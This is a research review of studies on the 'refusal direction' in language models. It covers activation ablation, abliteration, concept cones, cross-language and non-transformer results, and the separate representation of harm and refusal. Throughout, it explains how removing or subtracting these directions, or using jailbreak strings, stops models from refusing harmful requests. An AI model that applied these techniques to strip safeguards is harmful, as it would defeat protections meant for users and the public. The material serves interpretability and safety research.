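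The team also measured cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each actual next token. On the original models' answers to harmless prompts, ablation raised the loss in all 13 models, by 0.003 to 0.068. Some increase was to be expected, because the original models had chosen those tokens as the most probable. In Llama-3 8B, ablation raised the loss from 0.195 to 0.213. Subtracting the full steering vector stopped refusals equally well but raised the loss to 0.441. Activations on harmless prompts have only a small component along the direction, so ablation moves them slightly, while subtraction pushes them far outside the range that the model normally produces.

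### From one direction to a thin mechanism

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the safety training of open models is brittle, and their results support this well. The results are weaker evidence for what many readers concluded, that refusal is a thin addition to the model, because single directions are common. In a later comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the project's supervisor recalls already considering it standard wisdom at the time that most concepts correspond to a single direction. If an ordinary concept like gender also has one, having one doesn't make refusal shallow.

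The small side effects are also partly due to how the direction was selected. The team discarded every candidate that changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts by more than a set amount, so the chosen direction was bound to have fairly small effects on such prompts. The benchmark results are still informative, because the filter covered only the first token of 32 answers, and the discovery that any direction could pass it and still remove most refusals was new. But the results describe the least disruptive of the effective directions, which may not be typical of everything the model uses to refuse.

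A steady benchmark score after ablation of the refusal direction is also weak evidence about that direction in particular, because removing an arbitrary direction can have just as little effect. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, MMLU accuracy stayed within 2.1% of its original value after ablation of either the refusal direction or a random direction.

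Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which may hardly engage refusal, so they can miss effects that appear in free text. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free-text formats of WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Ablating the refusal direction barely changed the probability of the correct letter, but it made refusal less likely when the models had to answer the same kind of question in their own words.

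More sensitive tests have found side effects on tasks unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested the effects of abliteration, the popular name for removing the refusal direction, by having Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B predict each week whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The original models didn't refuse once in 10,800 decisions, yet publicly available abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Fafuła compared these versions only with the originals, so a different edit of similar size might have had similar effects.

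In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to Gemma3-27B's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. It said yes in 10.8% of cases, and in 63.8% after they ablated the refusal direction, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Four other models showed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that refusal training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, the training suppresses some reports that the model could otherwise make, an effect that none of the benchmarks in the 2024 study would have revealed.

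The edit removes only one dimension each time, but the team applied it to every token twice in every layer, before the attention block and again before the MLP. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, so a 100-token request with a 500-token answer involves 64 × 600 = 38,400 separate removals.

A replication on Llama-3.1-8B in July 2026 examined why removal needs so many layers. Ablating layer 12's direction in every layer left 3 apparent refusals out of 100 harmful requests. Ablating each layer's own direction also left 3, and doing so in every layer except layer 12 left 2. These were false positives, such as a compliant answer that contained the word "illegally". Layer 12 gave the most effective single direction, but it didn't need to be edited as long as the other layers were. The signal is evidently present in many layers, but each layer doesn't necessarily compute it afresh, because the edit at layer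 13 can remove whatever layer 12 wrote.

The 2024 study examined what produces the refusal signal in only one model, Qwen 1.8B. The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction normally drew on the words of the request. When the researchers appended a nonsense string known to defeat refusal, those heads drew on the string instead, and the component along the direction fell to about the level of a harmless prompt. The signal therefore depends on what these heads take from the request, but neither this experiment nor the results above show how much the model's knowledge and its understanding of the request contribute to it.

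In four model pairs, the base model's activations also lined up with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts, and much less on harmless ones. Post-training seems to have attached refusal to a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining. This supports the idea that post-training added little, but it counts against the idea that refusal depends on only a small part of what the model knows, since the distinction may draw on a great deal of the base model's knowledge.

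### Other languages and architectures

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages and tested 572 harmful prompts in each. Ablating the direction found with English prompts sharply increased compliance in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in the languages where the models had previously refused. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel. This is moderate evidence that the refusal signal arises after the model has extracted at least some of a request's meaning, since a direction that depended on a list of suspicious English words should be of little use in Thai.

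The partial exception was Yoruba, in which Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts before any edit. Adding a refusal direction reduced compliance less in Yoruba than in other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, the English direction cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct groups in other languages than in English. A model can have a working refusal direction in a language and still fail to refuse because it separates harmful from harmless requests poorly.

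A similar direction exists in Falcon-Mamba, which is not a transformer. It has no attention blocks and carries information between tokens through a continually updated state. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) removed the model's own refusal direction, which raised the share of unsafe answers from 10.5% to 41.5%. They then took the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B and mapped it into Falcon-Mamba with a rotation fitted to both models' activations on the same prompts. A rotation cannot stretch or reshape a space, so it has little freedom to create a direction that wasn't there. Removing the mapped direction from Falcon-Mamba produced 44.0% unsafe answers, compared with 9.0% for a random direction.

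The result was weaker in RWKV-6, another model without attention. Removing the imported direction raised unsafe answers from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction also raised them to 32.3%. In Zamba2, which combines attention with an attention-free design, the imported direction had a large effect at one site in the network and only a slight one at another. It seems a refusal direction can form without attention, though how completely one direction controls refusal varies between models.

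In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token through a few of many parallel MLPs called experts. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, subtracted a refusal vector at one layer in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE. The models then answered 65% to 95% of harmful requests, depending on the model and system prompt. A vector from a single expert achieved 78% of this effect on average when taken from the best layer and token for that expert, but 54% at the location of the original vector. The refusal signal is therefore spread unevenly over the experts, and some of it comes from outside them.

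Reblitz-Richardson ablated directions in GPT-OSS-20B instead of subtracting a vector, and found none that removed refusal cleanly. A direction from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals on new requests. One averaged over the model's written reasoning removed 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. The two studies used different requests, which may explain part of the disagreement. The type of edit probably matters too, because subtraction can push an activation further than ablation does. If a model represents refusal along several directions, subtracting a large enough vector along one of them could stop it from refusing, while ablating that direction might not.

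## 2025 and 2026: how many directions control refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction could control refusal in most of the models they tested, but not that it was the only direction that could. They computed all their candidates by the same subtraction of averages, so they could easily have missed others. From early 2025, researchers looked for more directions, and their counts range from one to more than five, largely because the studies counted different things.

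### Finding directions by optimisation

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of subtracting averages. They started from a random direction and adjusted it in small steps, keeping the model's weights fixed. The adjustments had three aims: ablating the direction should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged. They measured the third by the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the ablation. Arditi and colleagues had used a similar measure, but only to discard bad candidates, not to adjust the direction itself.

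The team tested seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the optimised direction removed refusals about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, with scores within 2.3 points of each other in every model. It also lowered TruthfulQA scores less, by an average of 3.1 points across the seven models, compared with 5.6 for the difference-in-means direction. Gemma 2 2B, for example, scored 55.8 before any edit, 47.8 after ablation of the difference-in-means direction and 51.4 after ablation of the optimised one.

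Part of the loss on TruthfulQA that Arditi and colleagues saw in every model therefore probably came from other things the subtraction had picked up along with refusal. The rest is harder to explain, since even the optimised direction lowered each model's score by between 1.8 and 4.4 points. Refusing and correcting a misconception may rely on some of the same mechanisms, or a cleaner direction may exist that the search didn't find.

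### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It consists of every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0,

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular basis directions and N is the cone's dimension. The weights can't be negative, because subtracting a basis direction would work against refusal. This makes a cone much smaller than the subspace that contains it. In a plane it covers a quarter of the directions, and in five dimensions only one in 32, since each of the five weights could otherwise have either sign.

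To test a cone, the team drew 256 random directions from it and ablated each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models, but as the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the results became much worse beyond four dimensions. Among Qwen 2.5 models, adding dimensions weakened the results less in larger models than in smaller ones. The team suggests this is because a larger model's residual stream has more room, with 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter version and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

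Five dimensions are about 0.1% of a space with 5,120 dimensions and about 0.3% of one with 1,536, so by this count the part of the activation that controls refusal is still tiny. These percentages don't measure how much of the activation's squared length lies in those dimensions. A single direction out of 4,096 can hold 9% of it, as in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.3. The percentages also don't measure how much of the model's knowledge goes into setting the activation's values along the five dimensions.

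A model can have a two-dimensional refusal cone even if its decision to refuse depends on one number, so a cone doesn't mean that the model decides to refuse in several separate ways. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of its components along b₁ and b₂ exceeds 5, and a harmful request produces a component of 3 along each, for a sum of 6. Ablating either direction reduces the sum to 3, and ablating the direction halfway between them reduces it to 0. Ablating any other mixture of the two with positive weights leaves a sum between 0 and 3, so each of these directions stops the refusal when ablated. Adding any of them to a harmless request's activation with a strength of 6 raises the sum from 0 to at least 6 and causes a refusal.

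This simple model also predicts that the basis directions, which form the edges of the cone, should have weak effects when the cone is wide. If five basis directions contributed equally to the sum, ablating one would lower it by only a fifth, which would often be too little. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that the basis directions tended to lose their effect first.

One result suggests that the directions in a cone are not fully interchangeable. The team drew several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and counted only the most effective one for each prompt. With few attempts, this removed more refusals than sampling the same number of answers under a single direction. The advantage disappeared with more attempts, because random variation between answers then mattered more than the choice of direction.

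### Perpendicular directions that still affect each other

Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers may then add less to that component. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They ablated each of the two in turn on 128 harmful prompts and measured the cosine between the activations and the other direction at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction lowered this cosine in later layers, so the two directions were not independent even though they were perpendicular.

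The team therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other in any layer studied. The researchers added this requirement to the search as another objective and found several directions that were each roughly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those found earlier. Each new direction tended to remove fewer refusals than the last, but still clearly more than a random direction did.

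In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no similar improvement. This is decent evidence that the difference-in-means direction misses part of what produces refusal in this model.

This is weaker evidence for the team's conclusion that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal. Representational independence tests whether two directions influence each other, but two directions that don't can still contribute to the same decision. In the example with the sum, b₁ and b₂ could be representationally independent, and ablating both would remove more of the sum than ablating one, even though a single threshold applies to the sum. The searches also all used the same target answers, which the team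 had produced with the difference-in-means direction. The team acknowledges that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Models in which one direction is not enough

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that ablating one direction left most refusals intact in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Ablating the difference-in-means direction raised the rate of harmful answers to the test prompts from 0% to only 7% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 6% in the larger one, though the same edit worked much better in the smaller Qwen3 models. The choice of direction doesn't seem to be the main problem, because ablating a direction optimised with Wollschläger and colleagues' method raised the rate to only 23% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

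With Winninger's own method, ablating more directions raised the rate in the 8-billion-parameter model from 20% with one direction to 62% with three and 73% with five. In the larger model, the rate was only 19% even with five directions. Ablating up to ten random directions changed nothing in either model, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the effect. Size alone probably doesn't explain the larger model's low rate, since ablating a single direction removed most refusals from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 in the 2025 study, although the two studies used different prompts and judges.

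The additional directions were much less effective when Winninger added them. Only the leading direction clearly made the 8-billion-parameter model refuse harmless requests. The next one did so for some prompts but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the remaining three did almost nothing. These directions don't form a concept cone, because every direction in a cone has to cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed.

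Only one direction reliably made the model refuse when added. Several independent triggers for refusal would explain the ablation results, but then adding any of them should make the model refuse. The extra directions may support a refusal but be unable to start one. Winninger also says an implementation mistake could have caused the asymmetry.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Everything so far concerns requests that models refuse because they are harmful. Models also decline to answer when they can't do a task or can't tell what the user wants. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 sets of prompts that models decline to answer, drawn from four public datasets. Seven concern harm or content policy. The other four contain questions that treat the model as a person, tasks it can't do (such as transcribing audio),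 incomplete requests and questions with no definite answer.

For each set of prompts, the team computed a difference-in-means direction in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest was −0.06 and the highest, between hate speech and help with crimes, was 0.92. Fresh samples of prompts from the same set gave directions with average cosines of about 0.97 or more, so sampling error explains little of the difference between directions from different sets. The directions fell into two groups, one for harm and policy and the other for requests the model couldn't fulfil.

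A cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence that two kinds of refusal have much in common, because the method can produce that value by itself. Ten of the 11 directions start from the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and the harmless average are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the harmless average meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5. The team also measured Gemma's activations just before the model's answer, a position where Reblitz-Richardson had found that chance cosines in OLMo-3 can reach 0.41. Changing the activations gives better evidence for a common component.

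Joad and colleagues added each direction while the models responded to 100 prompts that they should refuse and 100 harmless ones. With strong steering, every direction made Gemma refuse about 90% or more of both groups. The researchers conclude that all 11 directions act as one control with nearly the same trade-off between proper and excessive refusals. The directions did have the same kind of effect, but differences between them can't show when almost every answer is a refusal. At a more moderate strength, they made Gemma refuse 91% to 99% of the harmful prompts but anywhere from 38% to 82% of the harmless ones, so some directions had considerably stronger effects than others.

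The directions did change the reason the model gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma gave moral objections under some directions. Under the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, it explained that it was an AI and wasn't capable of stealing.

The team also ablated a single direction derived from safety prompts and tested Gemma on 47 prompts of each kind, all of which it had refused before. The table shows how many of each kind it still refused, the cosine similarity between that kind's direction and the general safety direction, and the main reason in Gemma's refusals when the team added that kind's own direction.

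| Kind of request | Cosine with general safety | Still refused after ablation | Main reason under its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 11% | Harm or ethics (100%) |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 0% | Harm or ethics (88%) |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% | Harm or ethics (72%) |
| Other safety concerns | 0.66 | 15% | Harm or ethics (56%) |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0% | Harm or ethics (100%) |
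| Unsafe requests with harmless lookalikes | 0.63 | 4% | Harm or ethics (60%) |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6% | Harm or ethics (100%) |
| No determinate answer | 0.31 | 45% | Lack of ability (92%) |
| Unsupported tasks | 0.30 | 45% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.23 | 45% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 34% | Unclear request (76%) |

Between 34% and 45% of the refusals unrelated to harm remained after ablation of the safety direction, so they must depend partly on something else. The direction also seems to carry some general tendency to decline, because more than half of these refusals disappeared even though it came from harmful prompts. Rates in Llama and Qwen were mostly similar, but the team tested those models on prompts that Gemma had refused, so the figures don't show how much the ablation changed either model.

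### Why addition and ablation give different counts

Adding a direction can make refusal look one-dimensional even when ablation does not. Suppose r is the direction that triggers refusal and s is another direction whose cosine with r is 0.5. Adding 10 times s raises the component along r by 5, and adding 20 times s raises it by 10, so a large enough multiple of s makes up for its poor match with r.

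Ablation has no strength to increase. If r and s have a cosine of 0.5 and an activation is 10r, its component along s is 5. Ablating s removes 5s, which lowers the component along r by only 2.5, a quarter of its value. For a cosine of c, adding s changes the component along r by c times the strength used, while ablating s from such an activation removes a share c² of that component.

The ablation results in Gemma fit this pattern. On 227 prompts of all kinds that the model had refused, ablating any one of the 11 directions removed at most 14.1% of refusals. Directions from an equal mixture of all 11 kinds removed 46% on average, as we would expect if mixing kept what the refusals had in common and averaged out the rest. But differences between kinds of refusal can't explain all of the failures, because the choice of prompts can evidently matter as much. The direction from the general safety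 set removed only 1.8% of refusals, while another from the same dataset removed 75.8% after Joad and colleagues filtered the prompts differently.

The team also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that the 11 kinds share. For each kind, they listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384) most specific to refused prompts. In a middle layer of Gemma, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features, compared with about 61 for two random lists. The team describes a small core of features shared by all 11 kinds and a longer tail of features that appear in only one or a few and reflect particular styles or subjects. The paper also reports that 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, which can't be right if some pairs share only 767.

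The real overlap may be smaller than these numbers. A sparse autoencoder activates only a few features for each token, so a list of 1,000 could include many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. More convincingly, steering with only the top ten features for each kind usually raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, much as the full directions had.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

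In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with abstentions for two other reasons, ambiguity and missing knowledge. One ambiguous question was "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", which has more than one answer unless the user gives a year. For missing knowledge, they asked about people and works that don't exist. They built pairs of prompts that shared a sentence template and differed only in the part that gave the model a reason to abstain.

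This design gives each kind of abstention its own matched set of answerable prompts, so the directions don't share a comparison set. The cosines were much lower than those Joad and colleagues found. In Qwen3-4B, the most effective directions had cosines of 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. The studies used different models and prompts, so the design may not account for the whole difference. Itai and colleagues interpret these values as a partly shared structure, but they don't compare them with the cosines expected by chance between real activations.

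The steering results are more direct evidence of some sharing. Subtracting the harm direction made the model less likely to abstain on questions about things that don't exist. In one case, it named an actress who had played a made-up character. The directions for harm and missing knowledge each affected all three kinds of abstention, but the ambiguity direction affected abstention over missing knowledge and hardly changed refusals of harmful requests. A model that stops refusing harmful requests may therefore become more likely to invent facts, which fits the drop in TruthfulQA scores that Arditi and colleagues found.

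Directions computed from matched pairs also had stronger effects than those computed the usual way, from harmful and harmless prompts in unrelated datasets. Some past failures to control a behaviour with one direction may therefore be due to poorly matched prompts.

### Steering dimensionality

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, defined the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions, t, that reliably controls it through both addition and ablation. For refusal, S_add(k) is the share of answers that become coherent refusals when the researchers add a vector from a k-dimensional subspace. S_abl(k) is the share that stop being refusals but remain coherent when they ablate the whole subspace. Below t, each extra dimension should improve control or at least not reduce it, and beyond t, further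 dimensions should add little. Both measures count only coherent answers, because a damaged model that produces nonsense has also stopped refusing.

The team tried subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals of harmful requests, they obtained directions from harmful and harmless prompts. One dimension was enough in both models, and adding more brought little improvement. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues.

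The team also studied refusal on instruction, where the prompt tells the model to decline every request, including a harmless question about nuclear fusion. They compared activations on the same question followed by either a refusal or a helpful answer. Even a five-dimensional subspace did not reliably control this kind of refusal. In Llama, ablating the subspace barely reduced refusals, while in Qwen it reduced them but also made many answers incoherent.

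This doesn't prove that refusal on instruction needs more than five dimensions, because a better contrast might need fewer. The team tested only the subspaces that three standard methods extracted from one contrast. That contrast came from finished answers, while the activations for harmful prompts came from before the model answered. It may therefore capture the text of a refusal instead of what leads a model to write one.

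There is firmer evidence that ablating the safety subspace did little to stop models from refusing when instructed to. Similarly, Llama 2 could still refuse under its default system prompt after its refusal direction was removed. At least in these models, some refusals do not depend on the safety direction.

Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with five-dimensional cones because steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions needed to control refusal, whereas a cone is a set of directions that can each control it. In the example with the sum, one direction is enough, and any direction in a two-dimensional cone can be used. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that three extraction methods gave different directions in Qwen2.5-3B, with comparable control over safety refusals.

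The distinction doesn't resolve every disagreement. In the two larger Qwen3 models, no single direction that Winninger tried was enough, so the minimum number of directions there seems to be more than one. The minimum also depends on which refusals one counts. A single safety direction removed nearly all of Gemma's refusals to help with crimes but left about a third to a half of its refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests.

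### Directions that work but that the model may not use

The directions a model uses when it refuses without any edit may differ from both the smallest set sufficient to control refusal and the full set that can affect it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* how large the gap can be for interchange patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. When a method learns which part to copy by looking for a large change in the output, copying that part can have more effect than copying the whole activation. In one published study of sentiment, a learned direction scored 109.8% on a measure on which copying the whole activation scored exactly 100%.

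Copying part of an activation can shift the output more than copying all of it, because the parts can have opposing effects. As long as the model responds roughly linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole activation shifts the output by 10 units and copying one part shifts it by 14, copying the remainder must shift it by −4. A search that rewards large effects will tend to pick the part that shifts the output by 14 and leave out the part that normally opposes it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the search objective, to match the effect of the whole activation instead of exceeding it, most of the excess disappeared.

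Some learned directions also changed the output at places in the network where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. In those cases, the direction could make the network behave a certain way, but this was not evidence that the network normally produced the behavior that way.

The search for refusal cones also selects directions for their effect on the output. Its third aim is to preserve answers to harmless requests, but it doesn't test whether the model itself uses the direction to refuse. Some directions in a five-dimensional cone could therefore stop refusals through a mechanism that the unedited model never uses. Difference-in-means directions are less prone to this problem because computing the averages involves no selection for a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying along them produces no excess, to a first approximation, if the paired prompts differ along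 a single direction and the type of prompt determines the answer. Arditi and colleagues reintroduced some selection for effect by choosing the most effective of many candidates.

Tanyel and Ayvaz limit their claims to interchange patching in base models. They did not test steering, ablation or chat models, so their figures can't show how much the refusal studies overstate anything. A comparable check for refusal would copy the component along each cone direction between matched harmful and harmless requests, then compare the effect with that of copying the whole activation. Wollschläger and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their five dimensions count the directions that can control refusal, but the models could use fewer, or more if the search missed some.

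## From July 2025: recognising harm and refusing are represented separately

The searches for more refusal directions did not establish what those directions represent. Harm and refusal had coincided in the data that Arditi and colleagues used, so their direction could have tracked either or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (July 2025) by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They found a second direction that tracks whether a request is harmful and persists under many of the methods that stop a model from refusing.

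### Two tokens, two groupings

The team had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests if the prompt lacks the template markers that normally follow the user's words. This suggested that refusal forms at those markers. They therefore recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which is the final marker. The model has processed the complete request by either token, so a difference between the two activations can't be due to missing words.

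At each token, Zhao and colleagues checked whether harmful requests that the model had answered, and harmless ones that it had refused, lay closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or to the cluster of answered harmless ones. At the instruction's last token, the answered harmful requests lay closer to the harmful cluster, and the refused harmless requests lay closer to the harmless cluster. At the prompt's last token, each kind lay closer to the opposite cluster. The activations therefore group by harm at the instruction's last token and by the model's response at the prompt's last token.

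An online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an objection to this reading. A model might answer a harmful request because it has misclassified it as harmless, in which case the activations at the final marker could still track harm, but inaccurately. Clusters can't show whether this happens, so the team used steering.

### The reply-inversion task

The harmfulness direction is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at the instruction's last token, and the refusal direction is its counterpart at the prompt's last token. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2, and Reblitz-Richardson later found 0.16 in GPT-OSS. Ablating the refusal direction therefore only slightly changes the activation's component along the harmfulness direction in the same layer.

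Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show whether steering made the model represent the request as harmful or only made it refuse.

The reply-inversion task tells these apart by requiring the model to answer harmful requests with a word of agreement and harmless ones with a word of refusal, the reverse of an ordinary conversation. The prompt contains a user's request, a question about whether it could cause harm, and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The table gives the two examples the team used to illustrate the results.

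| The user wants to make | Answer without steering | After steering along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the model already answered "No" without it. The bomb example is stronger evidence, because adding the direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which here means that making a bomb could not cause harm. If the direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The direction seems to make words of refusal more likely even where they express the wrong judgement. It might still make requests seem slightly more harmful, but a strong enough push towards "No" would hide that effect.

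Reblitz-Richardson repeated the task in two other models, where adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction clearly affects the judgement, but most replies didn't change, so the judgement probably doesn't depend on this direction alone. One possible reason is that a single averaged direction fits some requests poorly. According to the summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do.

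### From harm features to refusal features

Steering along the harmfulness direction causes refusals, which suggests that the model's representation of harm contributes to refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this link in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven kinds of harmful request, they selected autoencoder features that were closely aligned with the refusal direction and affected the opening of the answer. They called the features that appeared for all seven kinds refusal features, and found 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. They took the rest, which appeared for only some kinds, to represent particular harmful concepts, such as violence or drugs, and called them harm features.

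The researchers then suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the template markers, where refusal features are most active. Their activation fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when the researchers suppressed random sets containing 100 times as many features. The probability that the answer would begin with the "I" of a refusal fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

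In another experiment, they suppressed the harm features but held the refusal features at their original values. In Llama, this did little to stop refusals, as one would expect if the harm features act mainly through the refusal features. It had more effect in Gemma, where some harm features may influence the answer in other ways.

This is good evidence that harm information helps trigger refusal in both models, though the division between harm features and refusal features is rough. The team sorted features by how many kinds of request they appeared for, so some "harm" features could be refusal features that respond to one subject. The search also covered only features close to the refusal direction, so it may have missed harm features that point elsewhere. About half of the refusal features' activation remained, so refusal probably draws on more than the selected harm features. Researchers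 studied this question in OLMo-3 in 2026.

### What remains when a model stops refusing

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, generally suppressed the refusal signal. With some jailbreaks, the model complied even though its activations still represented the request as harmful.

Yeo and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with plainly worded versions of the same requests. In Llama, the jailbreaks lowered the activation of refusal features by 40% and of harm features by only 10%, which fits the account that the two are represented separately. In Gemma, the reductions were 73% and 49%. A jailbreak can therefore also weaken the model's recognition of harm, depending on the model and probably on the prompt.

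Further training can also stop refusals. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, which changed the models' responses but left the harm signal "largely unchanged". DPO had similarly left the toxic vectors in GPT-2 almost unchanged.

The third way is to edit the refusal direction out of the weights, which is called abliteration. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested base, chat and abliterated versions of four models with about a billion parameters or fewer. For each of the 12 versions, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and scored new prompts by their component along it. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The average AUROC was 0.982, and the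 abliterated versions came within 0.003 of the chat versions. Results were similar for versions of Qwen3.5 with up to 9 billion parameters.

Within each family, the base model also came within 0.013 of the others. Most of what this probe reads was evidently there before refusal training, so it isn't surprising that it remains after the refusal direction is removed. As with moral knowledge in OLMo-3, this doesn't show how much of that information refusal depended on.

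### What a successful probe can miss

A probe trained to detect harm may detect something else, such as punctuation. In the training data that Llorente-Saguer used, nearly all the harmful prompts ended with a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did. A classifier that used only punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99 before Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that harm probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of data lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets, which suggests that they had learned surface patterns. Llorente-Saguer's probe did much better on new datasets, with an average AUROC of at least 0.96, even when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. How well a harm probe generalises therefore depends heavily on how it was built and the data it is tested on.

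The direction a probe finds also depends on which tokens it uses. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the prompt's last token and another from the largest value of each activation entry across all the prompt's tokens. In the same layer, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart, a cosine of roughly 0.3, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. This weakens one argument for separate representations of harm and refusal, because Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different tokens, and that choice alone can produce a low cosine. The reply-inversion results are better evidence because they show that the directions have different effects.

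### Readable information that the output doesn't use

Two medical studies from 2026 tried to correct models' mistakes using information from the models' activations, to test whether the answers depend on what a probe can read.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 descriptions of patients and messages from them. Of these, 144 involved a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers identified 65 of the hazards (45%), but a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

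Part of that score may come from writing style. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe was also trained on physicians' labels of what counts as a hazard, whereas the model had only its instructions. The model may therefore have represented the relevant facts in its activations without combining them into a judgement.

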